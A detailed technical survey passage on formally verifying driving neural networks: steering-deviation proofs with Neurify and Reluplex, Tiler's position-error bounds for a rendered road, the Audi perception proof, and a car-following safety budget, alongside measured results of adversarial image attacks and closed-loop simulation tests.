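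This is partly because raising some pixel values shifts the steering left, while raising others shifts it right. A brightness change moves all the pixel values in the same direction, so many of these effects cancel out. Independent changes can raise some values and lower others so that all the effects add up.

The proof is also easier because only one number varies, so an analyst can split its range into a few small pieces. A brightness range of ±10 levels, for example, splits into ten pieces, each two levels wide. Each piece fits inside a pixel-wise set of ±1 level around a brightened or darkened copy of the image, and Neurify could handle sets of that size for half the images.

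The brightness proofs are also less useful because testing each whole grey level gives almost the same answer with less computation. A range of ±70 contains 141 such images, and a computer can run the network on all of them almost immediately, whereas four of Neurify's ten checks at that setting timed out after an hour. A proof also covers the fractional values in between. Proofs become more useful when several quantities like brightness vary together and there are too many combinations to test.

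The two perfect contrast scores cover only very small changes, since a factor of 0.99 or 1.01 changes even a white pixel by less than three levels. When the contrast could drop by half, Neurify proved one image safe, found violations for two and ran out of time on seven.

### What 30 degrees would mean for the car

How much a 30-degree tolerance allows depends first on whether the angle is that of the steering wheel or the road wheels. *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* (Shriver, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses the same Udacity recordings and describes the recorded angle as the position of the steering wheel. A network trained on those recordings therefore predicts a steering-wheel angle. With a steering ratio of 15, turning the steering wheel 30 degrees turns the road wheels 2 degrees.

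In the drift formula, a constant error of 2 degrees at the road wheels takes the example car (25 m/s, a 3 m wheelbase and 0.7 m of room) to the lane line in about 0.44 s. If the 30 degrees applied to the road wheels, the formula would give 0.11 s. Both times are only order-of-magnitude estimates. The 30-degree case implies a sideways acceleration of about 11 g, but ordinary tyres slide at roughly 1 g, and at 1 g the car would need about 0.38 s to cover 0.7 m. Even the 2-degree error implies 0.74 g, well above the range in which the kinematic model holds on a normal road.

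On the more favourable reading, a network judged "safe" could still make an error that takes the car out of its lane in about half a second. Neurify's tolerance is five times the allowable error for the example car with one second to correct itself, which was 0.39 degrees at the road wheels, or about 6 degrees at the steering wheel. The tolerance would be adequate at lower speeds. At 40 km/h, a 2-degree error at the road wheels takes a full second to use up 0.7 m, and the sideways acceleration is only 0.14 g. But that leaves no room for the network's nominal error, because Wang and colleagues measured the 30 degrees from the network's own output.

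The tolerance also looks wide compared with ordinary driving. *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* (Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues, 2019) reports that the steering values in the Udacity data have a standard deviation of 0.27 and that 70% of them are within 0.15 of straight ahead. The unit is uncertain. The paper describes the values as angles divided by 25, which would make the standard deviation about 7 degrees. *UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2026) treats the steering outputs of its networks, one of them trained on Udacity data, as radians, which would make it about 15 degrees. In either case, a network that always steered straight ahead would be within 9 degrees of the human driver in 70% of frames and would pass every Neurify check.

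This doesn't invalidate the proofs. Thirty degrees was a convenient threshold for demonstrating a new tool, and Wang and colleagues make no claim about lane keeping. The worst case on the safe images may be far below 30 degrees, but a yes/no check at a single threshold doesn't measure it.

### Smaller networks and a 10-degree tolerance

Shriver and colleagues reduced the tolerance to 10 degrees, which they considered more realistic. They also measured it from the recorded human steering angle instead of the network's output, so a proof limits the total error on that image, including the nominal error. At a steering ratio of 15 and a speed of 25 m/s, a 10-degree error takes the example car to the lane line in about 0.76 s. A correction within one second keeps the car from reaching the line at speeds up to about 68 km/h.

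Shriver and colleagues first ran Neurify on the full Nvidia design, DAVE-2, which has 82,669 neurons. For each of ten images, every pixel value could change by up to two levels. Neurify took an average of 5.6 hours per image and returned "unknown" for all ten. It also crashed on some attempts, so they report the best of up to five tries.

They solved this with a program that removes some of the network's layers and trains the smaller network to imitate the original's outputs, a procedure called distillation. Each round of training took about 11 hours. The proof applies only to the smaller network, so the car has to run that network. How closely it imitates the original therefore matters as much as whether Neurify can check it.

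| Version of DAVE-2 | Neurons | Mean squared difference from the original | Result for ten images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82,669 | 0 | 10 unknown |
| Two fully connected layers removed | 81,405 | 0.003 | 10 proved, just under 3 hours each |
| Two convolutional layers removed | 77,933 | 0.005 | 6 proved, 3 unknown, 1 timed out |
| Four convolutional layers removed | 56,621 | 0.008 | 10 proved, under 3 hours each |

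From the first row to the second, the number of neurons falls by only 1.5%, but the result changes from ten unknowns to ten proofs. The third network is smaller than the second but harder to verify. Neuron count is therefore a poor guide to what a tool can prove. With fewer layers, looseness in the bounds has fewer chances to compound, but each version also has newly trained weights, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

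The weights clearly affect what Neurify can prove. Shriver and colleagues also rebuilt the layer structure that Wang and colleagues had used, and Neurify proved the steering bound for all ten images in about 41 minutes each. The 2018 experiment used the same tool, layer structure and pixel change with a tolerance three times as wide, but Neurify proved the bound for one image and found violations for two. The images and training differed, and Shriver and colleagues don't explain the gap. One plausible reason is that training a network to imitate another network's outputs makes it smoother than training it directly on the recorded angles.

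Some of the proofs were probably easy because the network had been oversimplified. Reluplex accepts only fully connected layers, so Shriver and colleagues removed all five of DAVE-2's convolutional layers. Reluplex then proved the property for all ten images in less than a minute each. The reduced network's mean squared difference from the original was 0.062. If the steering values are spread as Chernikova and colleagues found, a network that gave the average angle for every image would differ by about 0.07. The reduced network's output therefore probably varied little with the road image, and a nearly constant output is easy to bound.

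Even the original DAVE-2 is not very accurate by lane-keeping standards. Its mean squared error against the human driver was 0.008. If the values are in radians, the typical error is about 5 degrees at the steering wheel, or 0.34 degrees at the road wheels, which is most of the 0.39-degree budget before anything disturbs the image. Human steering is a noisy reference, and errors that change sign from frame to frame largely cancel out, so the network may drive better than this figure suggests, but the error still leaves little room for a certified deviation.

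DroNet, a network for steering drones, was harder to check. It has over 475,000 neurons and takes greyscale images of 200 by 200 pixels. Ten checks concerned steering, with a 10-degree tolerance, and ten concerned the predicted probability of a collision. One tool, Planet, had 24 hours for each check and finished none on the original network. After Shriver and colleagues removed most of the layers and shrank the image to 10 by 10 pixels, Planet finished three.

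A faster tool, ERAN, ran on a reduced version of the network that kept the full image. Shriver and colleagues report eight properties as true and twelve as false, but "false" is too strong. In the mode they used, ERAN computes outer limits on the output, and they checked whether those limits stayed within the tolerance. A failed check may therefore only reflect a loose bound.

*Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks in Vision-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Bernardeschi, Lami and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for checking driving networks against imperceptible image changes. Unlike the earlier hard proofs on DAVE, its guarantees are probabilistic. They allow some chance that an image exceeds the limit, so they don't certify a bound on the worst-case deviation. Ghalan and colleagues returned to hard bounds in their 2026 fog and night study, with a steering tolerance of less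 than one degree.

### How far driving networks have outgrown the proofs

The DAVE network that Neurify checked has roughly 80,000 weights, counting from its layer sizes. In 2019, Chernikova and colleagues trained two larger steering networks on Udacity images. One had 25 million weights, about 300 times as many, and the other, based on the Nvidia design, had 467 million, about 6,000 times as many. Both still only turned one small image into one steering angle.

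Newer systems also differ in their inputs, outputs and architecture. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested Transfuser and Interfuser, which they regard as state-of-the-art end-to-end driving systems. Both take input from three cameras with overlapping views and other sensors such as lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and both output steering, throttle and brake. They rely on transformers, networks that compute how strongly each part of the input should influence each other part. This computation multiplies quantities that all depend on the image. The triangle relaxation for a single ReLU doesn't cover such products, so verifiers need separate relaxations for them, which further loosen the bounds.

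Competition tools have processed an image classifier with 138 million parameters, so the number of weights alone doesn't rule a network out. However, those tools checked class labels, not steering angles. In the studies above, the largest steering network for which all checks were proved is the 81,405-neuron version of DAVE-2, and the proofs cover ten images. None of those proofs covers a transformer, several cameras or a braking command.

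### What attacks on steering networks have measured

For networks beyond the reach of proofs, attacks provide the available evidence on worst-case deviation. Their headline figures need some unpacking.

Chernikova and colleagues report that small changes to 100 images raised the squared steering error by a median factor of 2.43 and a maximum factor of 69. The error itself therefore became about 1.6 times as large at the median and 8.3 times as large in the most extreme case. For 90% of the images, the change was so small that, spread evenly, it would come to about two-thirds of a grey level per pixel value.

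The factors are large partly because the starting errors were tiny. In the example that Chernikova and colleagues show, the predicted angle moved from −4.25 to −2.25 degrees. They give this image a squared error of 0.05 after the attack, which is inconsistent with the maximum of 0.014 they report elsewhere. Even the higher value corresponds to an error of only about 6 degrees by their scaling, or 13 degrees if the values are radians. Neither error would count as a violation under Neurify's 30-degree tolerance.

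Zhang and colleagues found much larger shifts. They looked for a single disturbance that pushes the steering to the right throughout a video and raises the speed command. They tested three networks, two trained on data from the CARLA driving simulator and one on real recordings.

| Network | Videos | Largest change per pixel value | Average steering shift | Frames shifted by more than 28° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
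| CILRS | 7 simulated | 2 levels | 29.2° | 45.4% |
| CILR | 7 simulated | 2 levels | 25.6° | 45.1% |
| MotionTransformer | 7 real | 5 levels | 3.54° | 5.3% |

For CILR, the largest average shift in any one video was 43.4 degrees over 66 frames, so the shift in single frames may have been larger. The shift for MotionTransformer was far smaller, even though the permitted change was larger. But MotionTransformer also receives a second input that describes motion between frames, and Zhang and colleagues left that input undisturbed, so the comparison doesn't show that networks trained on real images are more robust.

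Their comparison with older attacks shows that a weak attack can greatly understate the worst case. On the same CILRS videos, with the same limit of two levels, a simple one-step attack shifted the steering by an average of 1.0 degree. An engineer who tried only that attack might have concluded that the network was nearly immune, but its worst-case deviation was at least 29 times as large. The stronger attack also gives only a lower limit on the worst case, and it had to use one disturbance for every frame. A separate disturbance for each frame could shift the steering at least as far.

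### Why a steering error and a lane departure can come apart

All the steering figures so far are open-loop. The researchers altered recorded images and compared the network's outputs, but never used the altered commands to drive a car. The 43.4-degree average comes from a video in which the car stops for a red light, and turning the wheel of a stationary car doesn't move it out of its lane. The accompanying error in the acceleration command, which Zhang and colleagues convert to 26.3 km/h, would be more dangerous there.

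Sahu and colleagues ran closed-loop tests in CARLA. Transfuser and Interfuser each drove a 1,130 m route in dense traffic, with 20 camera frames per second. The researchers disturbed only the camera images, not the data from other sensors. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for every collision or traffic violation.

| System | Camera disturbance | Mean distance from lane centre | Route completed | Driving score |
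|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfuser | none | 0.23 m | 100% | 100 |
| Transfuser | blur, every frame | 1.47 m | 65% | 0.13 |
| Transfuser | blur, every fourth frame | 0.13 m | 100% | 18 |
| Transfuser | small bounded changes, every frame | 0.20 m | 100% | 23.4 |
| Interfuser | none | 0.14 m | 74% | 74.2 |
| Interfuser | blur, every frame | 5.13 m | 9% | 1.5 |
| Interfuser | blur, every fourth frame | 0.10 m | 75% | 26.1 |
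| Interfuser | small bounded changes, every frame | 0.11 m | 100% | 70 |

When every frame was blurred, both cars left their lanes and eventually got stuck against an obstacle. With blur in every fourth frame, they stayed as close to the lane centre as they had with clear images. The three clear frames in between, a span of 0.15 s, apparently gave the systems enough information to correct any error the blurred frame caused.

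The correction can also limit the effect of a constant error. Suppose a network turns the steering wheel by 10 degrees towards the centre for every metre the car is off-centre, and a disturbance adds a constant 2 degrees to the right. On a straight road, the car, if stable, settles where the two cancel, 0.2 m to the right of the centre. Without the correction, the same 2 degrees at the steering wheel would take the example car over the line in about 1.7 s at 25 m/s. With it, the car could tolerate a constant error of up to 7 degrees, provided the disturbance doesn't alter the correction.

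Liang, Jiao and colleagues, in *WIP*, observed both outcomes with openpilot in another closed-loop simulator. An altered patch of road surface made the car drift more than 1 m sideways, beyond the 0.735 m of room in a highway lane. The car entered the opposite lane and steered back only after passing the patch. With a weaker version of the patch, the car wobbled but stayed in its lane. Openpilot plans its path as a weighted mix of the detected lane lines and a path the network predicts directly. Near the patch, the network's confidence in the lane lines fell, so the plan relied more on the predicted path, which bent left. A bound on lane-line error alone would not have accounted for this shift in weight.

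A small steering error can still cause a lane departure if nothing corrects it. At 25 m/s, a constant error of half a degree at the steering wheel, one-sixtieth of Neurify's tolerance, takes the example car over the line in about 3.4 s. After the car drifts, its camera may also record the road from angles that are rare in the network's training data. The network's nominal error can then grow, even if the deviation caused by the disturbance stays the same.

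Accidents can also happen without any lane departure. Under small bounded image changes, Transfuser stayed slightly closer to the lane centre than with clear images (0.20 m instead of 0.23 m), but its driving score fell from 100 to 23.4. The penalty factors are 0.6 for hitting another vehicle and 0.65 for hitting a fixed object. The car completed the route, so only two collisions with vehicles and one with a fixed object would give a score of exactly 23.4.

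These results come from a single route and vary erratically. With the same small image changes in only every fourth frame, Transfuser scored 1.1, far worse than with changes in every frame. Differences in how the traffic developed may explain much of that gap, so the individual scores deserve little weight. The collisions still show a limit of any bound on steering alone, because the car can hold its lane and fail to brake.

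## Bounding position error against the true position in a rendered road scene

A proof that a network's output barely changes does not show that the output is correct. Shriver and colleagues addressed this by measuring error against the recorded human steering angle, but only for ten images. *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (Yang and Rinard, 2019) bounded the error against the true position for every image a camera could take of a simple road.

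Bounding the error against the true position requires the correct answer for images that nobody has taken. The method starts from the camera's true state, meaning its sideways offset from the road's centreline and its viewing angle. A camera model computes the image that would be taken from that state, so the state is the correct answer for the image. The bound covers every image that the model produces from the permitted states. If several states produce the same image, the error is measured from the state furthest from the network's estimate. The resulting bound includes the nominal error.

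### A flat road under a black sky

The scene is a flat, straight road with a centreline and two side lines. Yang and Rinard suggest reading one length unit as about 5 cm, which makes each lane 2.5 m wide and puts the camera 1 m above the road. Only the camera's offset and angle vary. The offset ranges from −40 to 40 units (2 m either side of the centreline) and the angle from −60 to 60 degrees. For each pixel of a 32 × 32 grey image, the camera model follows a ray into the scene and copies the brightness of the point it hits. The upper half of the image is always black sky.

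The network has two convolutional layers with 16 and 32 filters, a layer of 100 neurons, and two outputs, one for the offset and one for the angle. Its layer sizes imply roughly 5,000 to 6,000 ReLUs, about half as many as in the DAVE network that Neurify checked. It was trained on 130,000 images made with the same camera model. The images cover a slightly wider range of states than the proof does, so they include examples on both sides of every boundary of the proof's range.

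### The error bound for one tile

The algorithm, Tiler, cuts the state space into small rectangles, or tiles. For each tile it takes the range of true values, from l to u. It then computes the lowest and highest brightness that each pixel can have while the camera moves within the tile. Together these pixel ranges form a box that contains all the tile's images. A solver bounds the network's output over the box, from l′ to u′, and the error bound for the tile is

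tile error = max(u′ − l, u − l′)

The first term covers network estimates that are too high, and the second covers those that are too low. The largest tile error bounds the error across the whole scene.

If the true offset in a tile lies between 0.10 and 0.12 m and the output over the box lies between 0.08 and 0.17 m, the output can exceed the true offset by at most 0.17 − 0.10 = 0.07 m and fall below it by at most 0.12 − 0.08 = 0.04 m. The error bound is the larger of the two, 0.07 m.

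The network's actual worst error on this tile could be much smaller. Suppose it is 0.03 m, which occurs when the camera is at 0.12 m and the network puts it at 0.15 m, and suppose no image from the tile gives a higher output. The 0.07 m could then build up like this:

| Step | Bound so far | Added |
|---|---|---|
| Actual worst error (0.15 − 0.12) | 0.03 m | – |
| Tile width: the formula compares 0.15 with the lowest true value, 0.10 | 0.05 m | 0.02 m |
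| Image enclosure: the box also holds impossible images, one of which gives 0.16 | 0.06 m | 0.01 m |
| Network relaxation: the solver can only prove that the output stays below 0.17 | 0.07 m | 0.01 m |

The tile-width part is at most the width of the tile, but it never disappears, since even a perfect network would get a bound of 0.02 m here. The relaxation part is zero in the road study because Yang and Rinard used an exact mixed-integer program. The remaining part comes from the image enclosure.

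A tile has only two free numbers, but its box has one for each of the 512 pixels below the horizon. One pixel may be brightest when the camera is at the left edge of the tile and another when it is at the right edge, but the box allows both pixels to be at their brightest at once. The width of each pixel's range depends on the dimensions of the scene. At the edge of a side line, the brightness rises from 0.3 to 1.0 over two units, so moving the camera sideways by 0.1 units (5 mm) can change a pixel there by about 9 of 255 grey levels. Turning the camera has a larger effect. Straight ahead, the first row of pixels below the horizon shows road 250 units away, where a turn of 0.1 degrees shifts the view by 0.44 units and can change a pixel by up to 39 grey levels. Only pixels near a line edge change this much, but the network depends on those pixels to locate the camera.

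### What the proof found

Yang and Rinard used 960,000 tiles, each measuring 0.1 units by 0.1 degrees. Each tile required solving four optimisation problems to find the maximum and minimum of each output. The run took about 15 hours on 40 processors, or a little over half a second of processor time per problem. To judge how loose the bounds were, they also ran the network on images from a grid of states with a spacing of 0.05 and recorded the largest errors.

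| | Offset | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Global error bound | 12.66 units (0.63 m) | 7.13° |
| Largest error in the sampled images | 9.12 units (0.46 m) | 4.08° |
| Looseness | at most 1.39 | at most 1.75 |
| Error bound that holds for 99% of the state space | 2.65 units (0.13 m) | 3.69° |
| Gap between bound and sampled error, for 99% of the state space | below 1.41 units (0.07 m) | below 1.9° |

The global offset bound exceeds the largest sampled error by 3.54 units. Tile width accounts for at most 0.1 units of that gap. The rest comes from the image enclosure or from real errors at states that were not sampled.

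In the scene's 2.5 m lane, a car 1.8 m wide has 0.35 m of room on each side. The global bound of 0.63 m and the sampled error of 0.46 m both exceed that, so a tighter proof wouldn't help, because the network itself is too inaccurate in its worst states. The offset bound of 0.13 m, which holds across 99% of the state space, would fit. That percentage measures area on the grid and gives a camera pointing 60 degrees away from the road the same weight as one pointing straight ahead, so it doesn't show how often a car on a normal drive would be in the remaining 1%.

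The angle bound may be harder to tolerate. Suppose a controller turns the steering wheel 10 degrees for each metre of offset and 1 degree for each degree of heading. A constant angle error of 3.69 degrees then makes the car settle 0.37 m from where it should be, which is more than the 0.35 m available. Yang and Rinard don't connect their bounds to a controller, so they give no error budget to compare the bounds with.

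Smaller tiles give tighter bounds but take longer. Yang and Rinard measured how much of the state space Tiler could prove had errors below 2.65 units and 3.69 degrees, thresholds they took from their first run. The figure was 13.5% with tiles of 0.4, 85.2% with tiles of 0.2, and 99.7% with tiles of 0.05, but the 0.05 run took 45.5 hours. Starting with tiles of 0.2 and splitting only those that failed, down to a minimum of 0.05, gave the same 99.7% in 9.05 hours. Above 0.2, the total time rises again because wider pixel ranges leave more ReLUs unstable, which makes each problem harder.

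### Camera noise and images outside the covered set

The camera model in the road study has no noise, and the paper reports no error bounds for a noisy camera, but Yang and Rinard explain how to include noise. If the noise has a fixed limit, the analyst widens every pixel range by that limit, and the bound still holds in all cases. Gaussian noise has no limit, so the ranges can cover only most of it, and the bound holds with a stated probability. Both methods enlarge the boxes, which can only loosen the bounds.

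Without this widening, almost any noise takes an image out of the covered set. The sky pixels have the same value in every box, so changing one of them by one grey level puts the image outside the set.

Tiler can detect such images because it stores the boxes. It searches for boxes that contain each new image and, if it finds none, flags the image as having no guarantee. Otherwise, the largest error bound among the matching boxes' tiles applies to the image. A car could look up a local bound for each frame this way instead of computing one. Searching all the boxes took 1.04 s per image. Yang and Rinard cut this to 0.04 s by searching only tiles with true positions within the global error bound of the network's estimate.

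Yang and Rinard tested the detector on 500 images from the camera model, 500 with random changes to each pixel, and 500 from a different road with wider lanes and a double centreline. It classified all 1,500 correctly. Success on the first group was almost guaranteed, because every image from the camera model lies in a box by construction. The sky pixels alone are enough to identify the second group. The road in the third group also differed greatly from the original. In slides for a talk about the method, Yang and Rinard describe a similar test in which the lane widens from 50 to 60 units.

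A box can also contain invalid images, which the camera model does not produce. In an earlier version of the paper, Yang and Rinard state that the network's output for such an image is still close to its output for some valid image in the same box, and that the error bound applies to that valid image. The accuracy of the estimate for the invalid image depends on whether its true position is also close to that of the valid image.

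### Signs seen by a laser scanner

The second case study does include noise. A lidar sensor measures distances along 32 × 32 laser beams, and a network uses them to decide whether a road sign is square, triangular or round. The sensor can be 30 to 60 units from the sign and up to 45 degrees to either side. Each measured distance has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 units. Yang and Rinard widened every range by five standard deviations, so a measurement lies inside its box with probability above 99.9%.

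They also tried a binarised network, whose weights can only be −1, 0 or 1 and whose neurons output only 0 or 1. A logic solver can check such a network exactly.

| Tiles per sign shape | Ordinary network | Binarised network |
|---|---|---|
| 5,400 | 96.9% verified in 4.8 h | 96.3% in 35 s |
| 21,600 | 98.6% in 9.9 h | 98.3% in 3 min |
| Split only where needed | 98.6% in 2.1 h | 98.3% in 35 s |

For triangular signs, the proof covers every tile. The image enclosure is the only source of looseness here, because the shape is the same throughout a tile and both solvers are exact. Yang and Rinard examined some of the failures and found that the box was too large in cases where the misread input didn't look like the sign. Where the input did look like the sign, the failure points to a real weakness in the network.

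### The guarantee stops at the edge of the model

The road study proves its bound for a world without bends, hills, shadows or other cars. The detector catches many scenes that break these assumptions, but not all. Suppose the camera sits 1.2 m above the road instead of 1 m, and the lanes and their markings are also 20% wider. If the car's offset is 20% larger too, every ray hits a point of the same brightness as before, so the image is identical and the detector accepts it. A car that is really 2.4 m from the centreline therefore produces the image for 2 m, which can add as much as 0.4 m of error that the bound doesn't include.

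Adding the missing variables to the state would greatly increase the running time. If the camera could also tilt up and down, and Tiler divided the tilt into 100 steps, there would be 96 million tiles, and the 15-hour run would take about two months. A second such variable would increase that to 17 years. Splitting only the tiles that fail would reduce the time, but not by enough to cover many variables. The pixel ranges would also be harder to compute. In the road scene, brightness changes only across the road, so the program needs only the leftmost and rightmost points that a ray can reach. If a tree cast a shadow on the road, those two points would no longer be enough.

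Yang and Rinard expect the method to work for problems with few state variables and an observation process "that can be precisely modelled". In their lecture *Verification of Deep Learning Models*, they leave open how to obtain guarantees for real operating conditions.

### The Audi network, where a classifier replaces the camera model

Also in 2019, Cheng, Huang and colleagues tried to avoid using a camera model in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*. They examined an Audi network that uses camera images to calculate the next point and heading for the car to follow, as a backup for a conventional perception system. The images came from one stretch of the German A9 motorway, in varying weather and lanes.

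The aim was to prove statements such as "if the road bends right, the network never suggests steering far left". Nobody can write "the road bends right" as a condition on pixel values, so a small classifier was trained to recognise it. The classifier reads the values of neurons in one of the Audi network's last layers rather than the image, so the solver only has to analyse the layers after that one. The solver searches for neuron values at which the classifier reports a right bend while the network steers far left. If there are none, the statement holds for every image that the classifier recognises as a right bend.

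The solver also needs limits on the neuron values. If these limits cover every possible combination of pixels, they include images that no road camera would produce, and the proof fails on those. Cheng and colleagues instead used the lowest and highest values that the training data produced, and sometimes also limited the difference between neighbouring neurons. A monitor in the car has to check each new frame against these limits and warn when the proof no longer applies.

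Under these assumptions, they proved that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. They couldn't prove that it never suggests going straight in a right bend, and they suspect the network itself is the reason. For other cars in adjacent lanes, the approach failed earlier, because the classifier did barely better than chance. A network that only plans a path tends to discard information about those cars before its last layers.

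Unlike Tiler's proof, this one covers real camera images, but it depends on the classifier. Cheng and colleagues assume that a classifier that makes no mistakes on the training images makes none on any other image. If that is false, there is some probability γ that a frame shows a right bend and the classifier misses it. The guarantee then holds only with probability 1 − γ, and only if the network also behaved safely on any training images that the classifier missed. The paper gives no value for γ. With Tiler, the correct answer for each covered image follows from geometry, and no part of the specification is learned.

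The Audi proof is also much coarser. It excludes one region of outputs and doesn't limit the error in metres or degrees, so an engineer can't compare it with an error budget. Getting a limit in metres this way would require the classifier to recognise, for instance, all images in which the car is 0.10 to 0.12 m off-centre. It would need to be about as accurate as the proof requires the network to be, using only the network's own neurons.

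## A camera-based car-following system whose safety proof just succeeds

The Audi proof gave no error in metres, so nobody could compare it with an error budget. In their 2022 study, Wang and colleagues made that comparison for a simulated car that keeps its distance from the car ahead. They certified that its distance estimate is never off by more than 0.1298 and calculated that the car stays safe with errors of up to 0.14, so the proof succeeds, with the certified error 7% below the limit.

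### The car, the camera and the controller

The following car has a camera that takes colour images of 24 × 48 pixels, or 3,456 values. From each image, a network with three convolutional and two fully connected layers estimates the distance to the car ahead. Wang and colleagues trained it on 100,000 images and ran the car in Webots, a robot simulator. They assume that the car knows its own speed exactly. Ten times a second, the controller sets the acceleration u:

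u = 0.3617 · (estimated distance − 1.2) − 0.8582 · (own speed − 0.4)

The car speeds up when the gap looks larger than 1.2 and slows down when its speed is above 0.4. The paper gives no units, but metres and metres per second would fit a model-scale car. The car is safe while the distance d is between 0.5 and 1.9 and its speed v is between 0.1 and 0.7. The lead car's speed varies at random between 0.2 and 0.6. From one step to the next, the car moves according to

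d next = d + 0.1 · (lead speed − v) − 0.005u + model error of at most 0.0005  
v next = v + 0.1u + model error of at most 0.00003

The model errors cover the difference between these equations and the simulator. The published equation multiplies the lead car's speed by 1 instead of 0.1, which must be a misprint. With a factor of 1, a fast lead car could widen the gap by 0.2 in one step, and the car behind could close at most 0.03 of that. A similar model from the same research group, in *Opportunistic Intermittent Control with Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2020), multiplies by the step length of 0.1 s.

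The disturbance set allows every pixel value to change by up to two grey levels (2/255). The bound on the network is global and holds for every image whose pixel values lie between those of a darkest and a brightest permitted image.

### Safe now and safe from now on

A car can be inside all its safe ranges and still be about to leave them. Suppose the gap is 0.55, the following car drives at 0.7 and the lead car at 0.2. The controller brakes, but two steps later the gap is 0.46, below its safe range.

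An invariant set excludes such states. Once the car's distance and speed are inside the set, no permitted combination of lead-car speeds, estimation errors and model errors can move them outside it. If the whole set lies within the safe ranges, the car stays safe indefinitely, as long as the equations describe the car correctly.

One way to find such a set is to start with all safe states, remove every state from which some permitted disturbance leads outside the set, and repeat with the states that remain. *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions* (2026) proves that this shrinking sequence converges to the largest invariant set. Stopping before it converges generally does not give an invariant set, as *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems* (2016) points out for the related problem in which the controller has not yet been chosen.

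Huang and colleagues build the set from the disturbances instead. Write W for all the pushes that the disturbances can give the car in one step, and M for the matrix that carries the controlled car's state from one step to the next. The car's present state is then the sum of the latest push, the previous push after one step of control, the one before that after two steps, and so on:

W ⊕ MW ⊕ M²W ⊕ … ⊕ MⁿW

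The symbol ⊕ means adding every element of one set to every element of the other. In the car-following system, the controller shrinks the effect of each past disturbance by about 4% per step in the long run, so the terms shrink toward zero. The analyst can therefore stop after n steps and enlarge the result slightly to cover the remaining terms.

Wang and colleagues computed an invariant set in a similar way. They found an error budget of 0.14, meaning that the car stays safe as long as the distance estimate is never off by more than that.

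### What uses up the room

The target distance of 1.2 leaves 0.7 of room on either side. The controller uses most of that room because it doesn't measure the lead car's speed. Behind a lead car driving at a steady 0.2, the following car also settles at 0.2. Its acceleration is then zero, so the control formula gives an estimated distance of 1.2 − 0.2 × 0.8582 / 0.3617, or 0.73. If the estimate is also always 0.14 too high, the true distance is 0.59.

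A lead car that changes speed at the wrong moments makes this worse, because the following car overshoots. Working out the sum of pushes with the published numbers (and 0.1 in place of the misprint) gives the largest shift that each disturbance can cause:

| Disturbance | Shift in distance | Shift in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Lead car's speed | 0.535 | 0.217 |
| Model error | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| Distance estimate off by up to 0.14 | 0.152 | 0.081 |
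| Total | 0.70 | 0.304 |
| Room available | 0.70 | 0.300 |

The distance limits alone give a budget of 0.139, which rounds to the published 0.14. The speed limits give only about 0.133, because an error of 0.14 could, in the worst case, take the car to a speed of 0.704. Wang and colleagues don't describe their computation in enough detail to explain the difference. Their certified error of 0.1298 is below both figures, so the conclusion holds, but the margin may be smaller than the published budget suggests.

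### Adding up the error

The network's nominal error is at most 0.0730 on the dataset, and the certified bound on the deviation under disturbance is 0.0568:

0.0730 + 0.0568 = 0.1298, which is less than 0.14

The nominal error of 0.0730 left 0.067 of the 0.14 error budget for the deviation. If the certified bound had been more than about 18% larger, the proof would have failed, even though the network, the controller and the car's behaviour would have been the same. If the budget is really 0.133, an increase of about 5% would have been enough.

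An engineer who saw only the failed proof might retrain the network or make the controller more cautious, even though a longer computation would have proved the system safe.

### What the simulation adds

Wang and colleagues also drove the car in Webots while an attack altered its camera images. They report more than 1,000 minutes of simulation, or over 600,000 images at ten per second.

| Largest change per pixel value | Distance error above 0.14 | Unsafe states |
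|---|---|---|
| 2 levels | never | never |
| 5 levels | sometimes | none observed |
| 10 levels | not reported | in about 17% of runs |

The first row is weak support for the proof because its attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes only a single step in the direction that most increases the error. A simple one-step attack missed almost all of the worst case on the CILRS steering network.

The other rows show that the budget is conservative. At five levels the error sometimes exceeded 0.14 without harm, which is expected because the worst case requires estimation errors and lead-car speeds to combine in the most damaging order over many steps. At ten levels the car did reach unsafe states, so some limit on the error is necessary.

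### How loose the bound could have been

The paper doesn't report the largest deviation that an attack found at two levels, so we can't tell directly how loose the 0.0568 bound is, but the result at five levels gives a rough limit. If the nominal error in those frames was at most 0.073, the disturbance must have added more than 0.067 to push the total above 0.14. A five-level change can be split into three steps of less than two levels each, and at least one of these steps must have moved the estimate by more than 0.022. The true worst-case deviation at two levels is therefore between about 0.022 and 0.057, and the certified bound is at most about 2.5 times the true value.

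On the largest digit network in the same study, the certified bound was up to 2.93 times the deviation that the attack found. If the bound for the car-following network had been that loose, it would have been between 0.065 and 0.166. Almost all of that range is above the 0.067 that the safety proof allows, so the proof would very probably have failed.

Later the same year, the group's *A Tool for Neural Network Global Robustness Certification and Training* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reported much looser results on other networks. The group replaced most of the optimisation with back-substitution on a graphics processor. They also split neurons by whether the difference between the two network copies is positive or negative, which tightened the bounds on the digit networks by 6% to 30%. They then tried both methods on networks that classify small colour photographs.

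| Network | Neurons | Largest deviation found by attack | Twin-network bound | Newer bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 5,824 | 0.519 | 1.521 | 1.412 |
| Photographs | 6,352 | 0.817 | 291 | 261 |
| Photographs | 10,816 | 1.136 | 1,287 | 848 |

The smaller photograph network has only 9% more neurons than the digit network, and its permitted pixel change was about eight times smaller. Yet its twin-network bound is about 356 times what the attack found, compared with about 3 times for the digit network. A bound that loose would be useless for any error budget. The photograph network has one more convolutional layer and processes more varied images, and the experiment doesn't show which of these matters more. So the success with the car-following network doesn't mean the method would work on a slightly larger one.

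Training can shrink the bound. When Wang and colleagues added the certified bound to the training loss, the bound for the largest photograph network fell from 848 to 56, but its accuracy on test images also fell, from 75.6% to 69.4%. A distance network trained this way might have a larger nominal error. Since the safety argument adds the two errors, the training helps only if the certified deviation falls by more than the nominal error rises.

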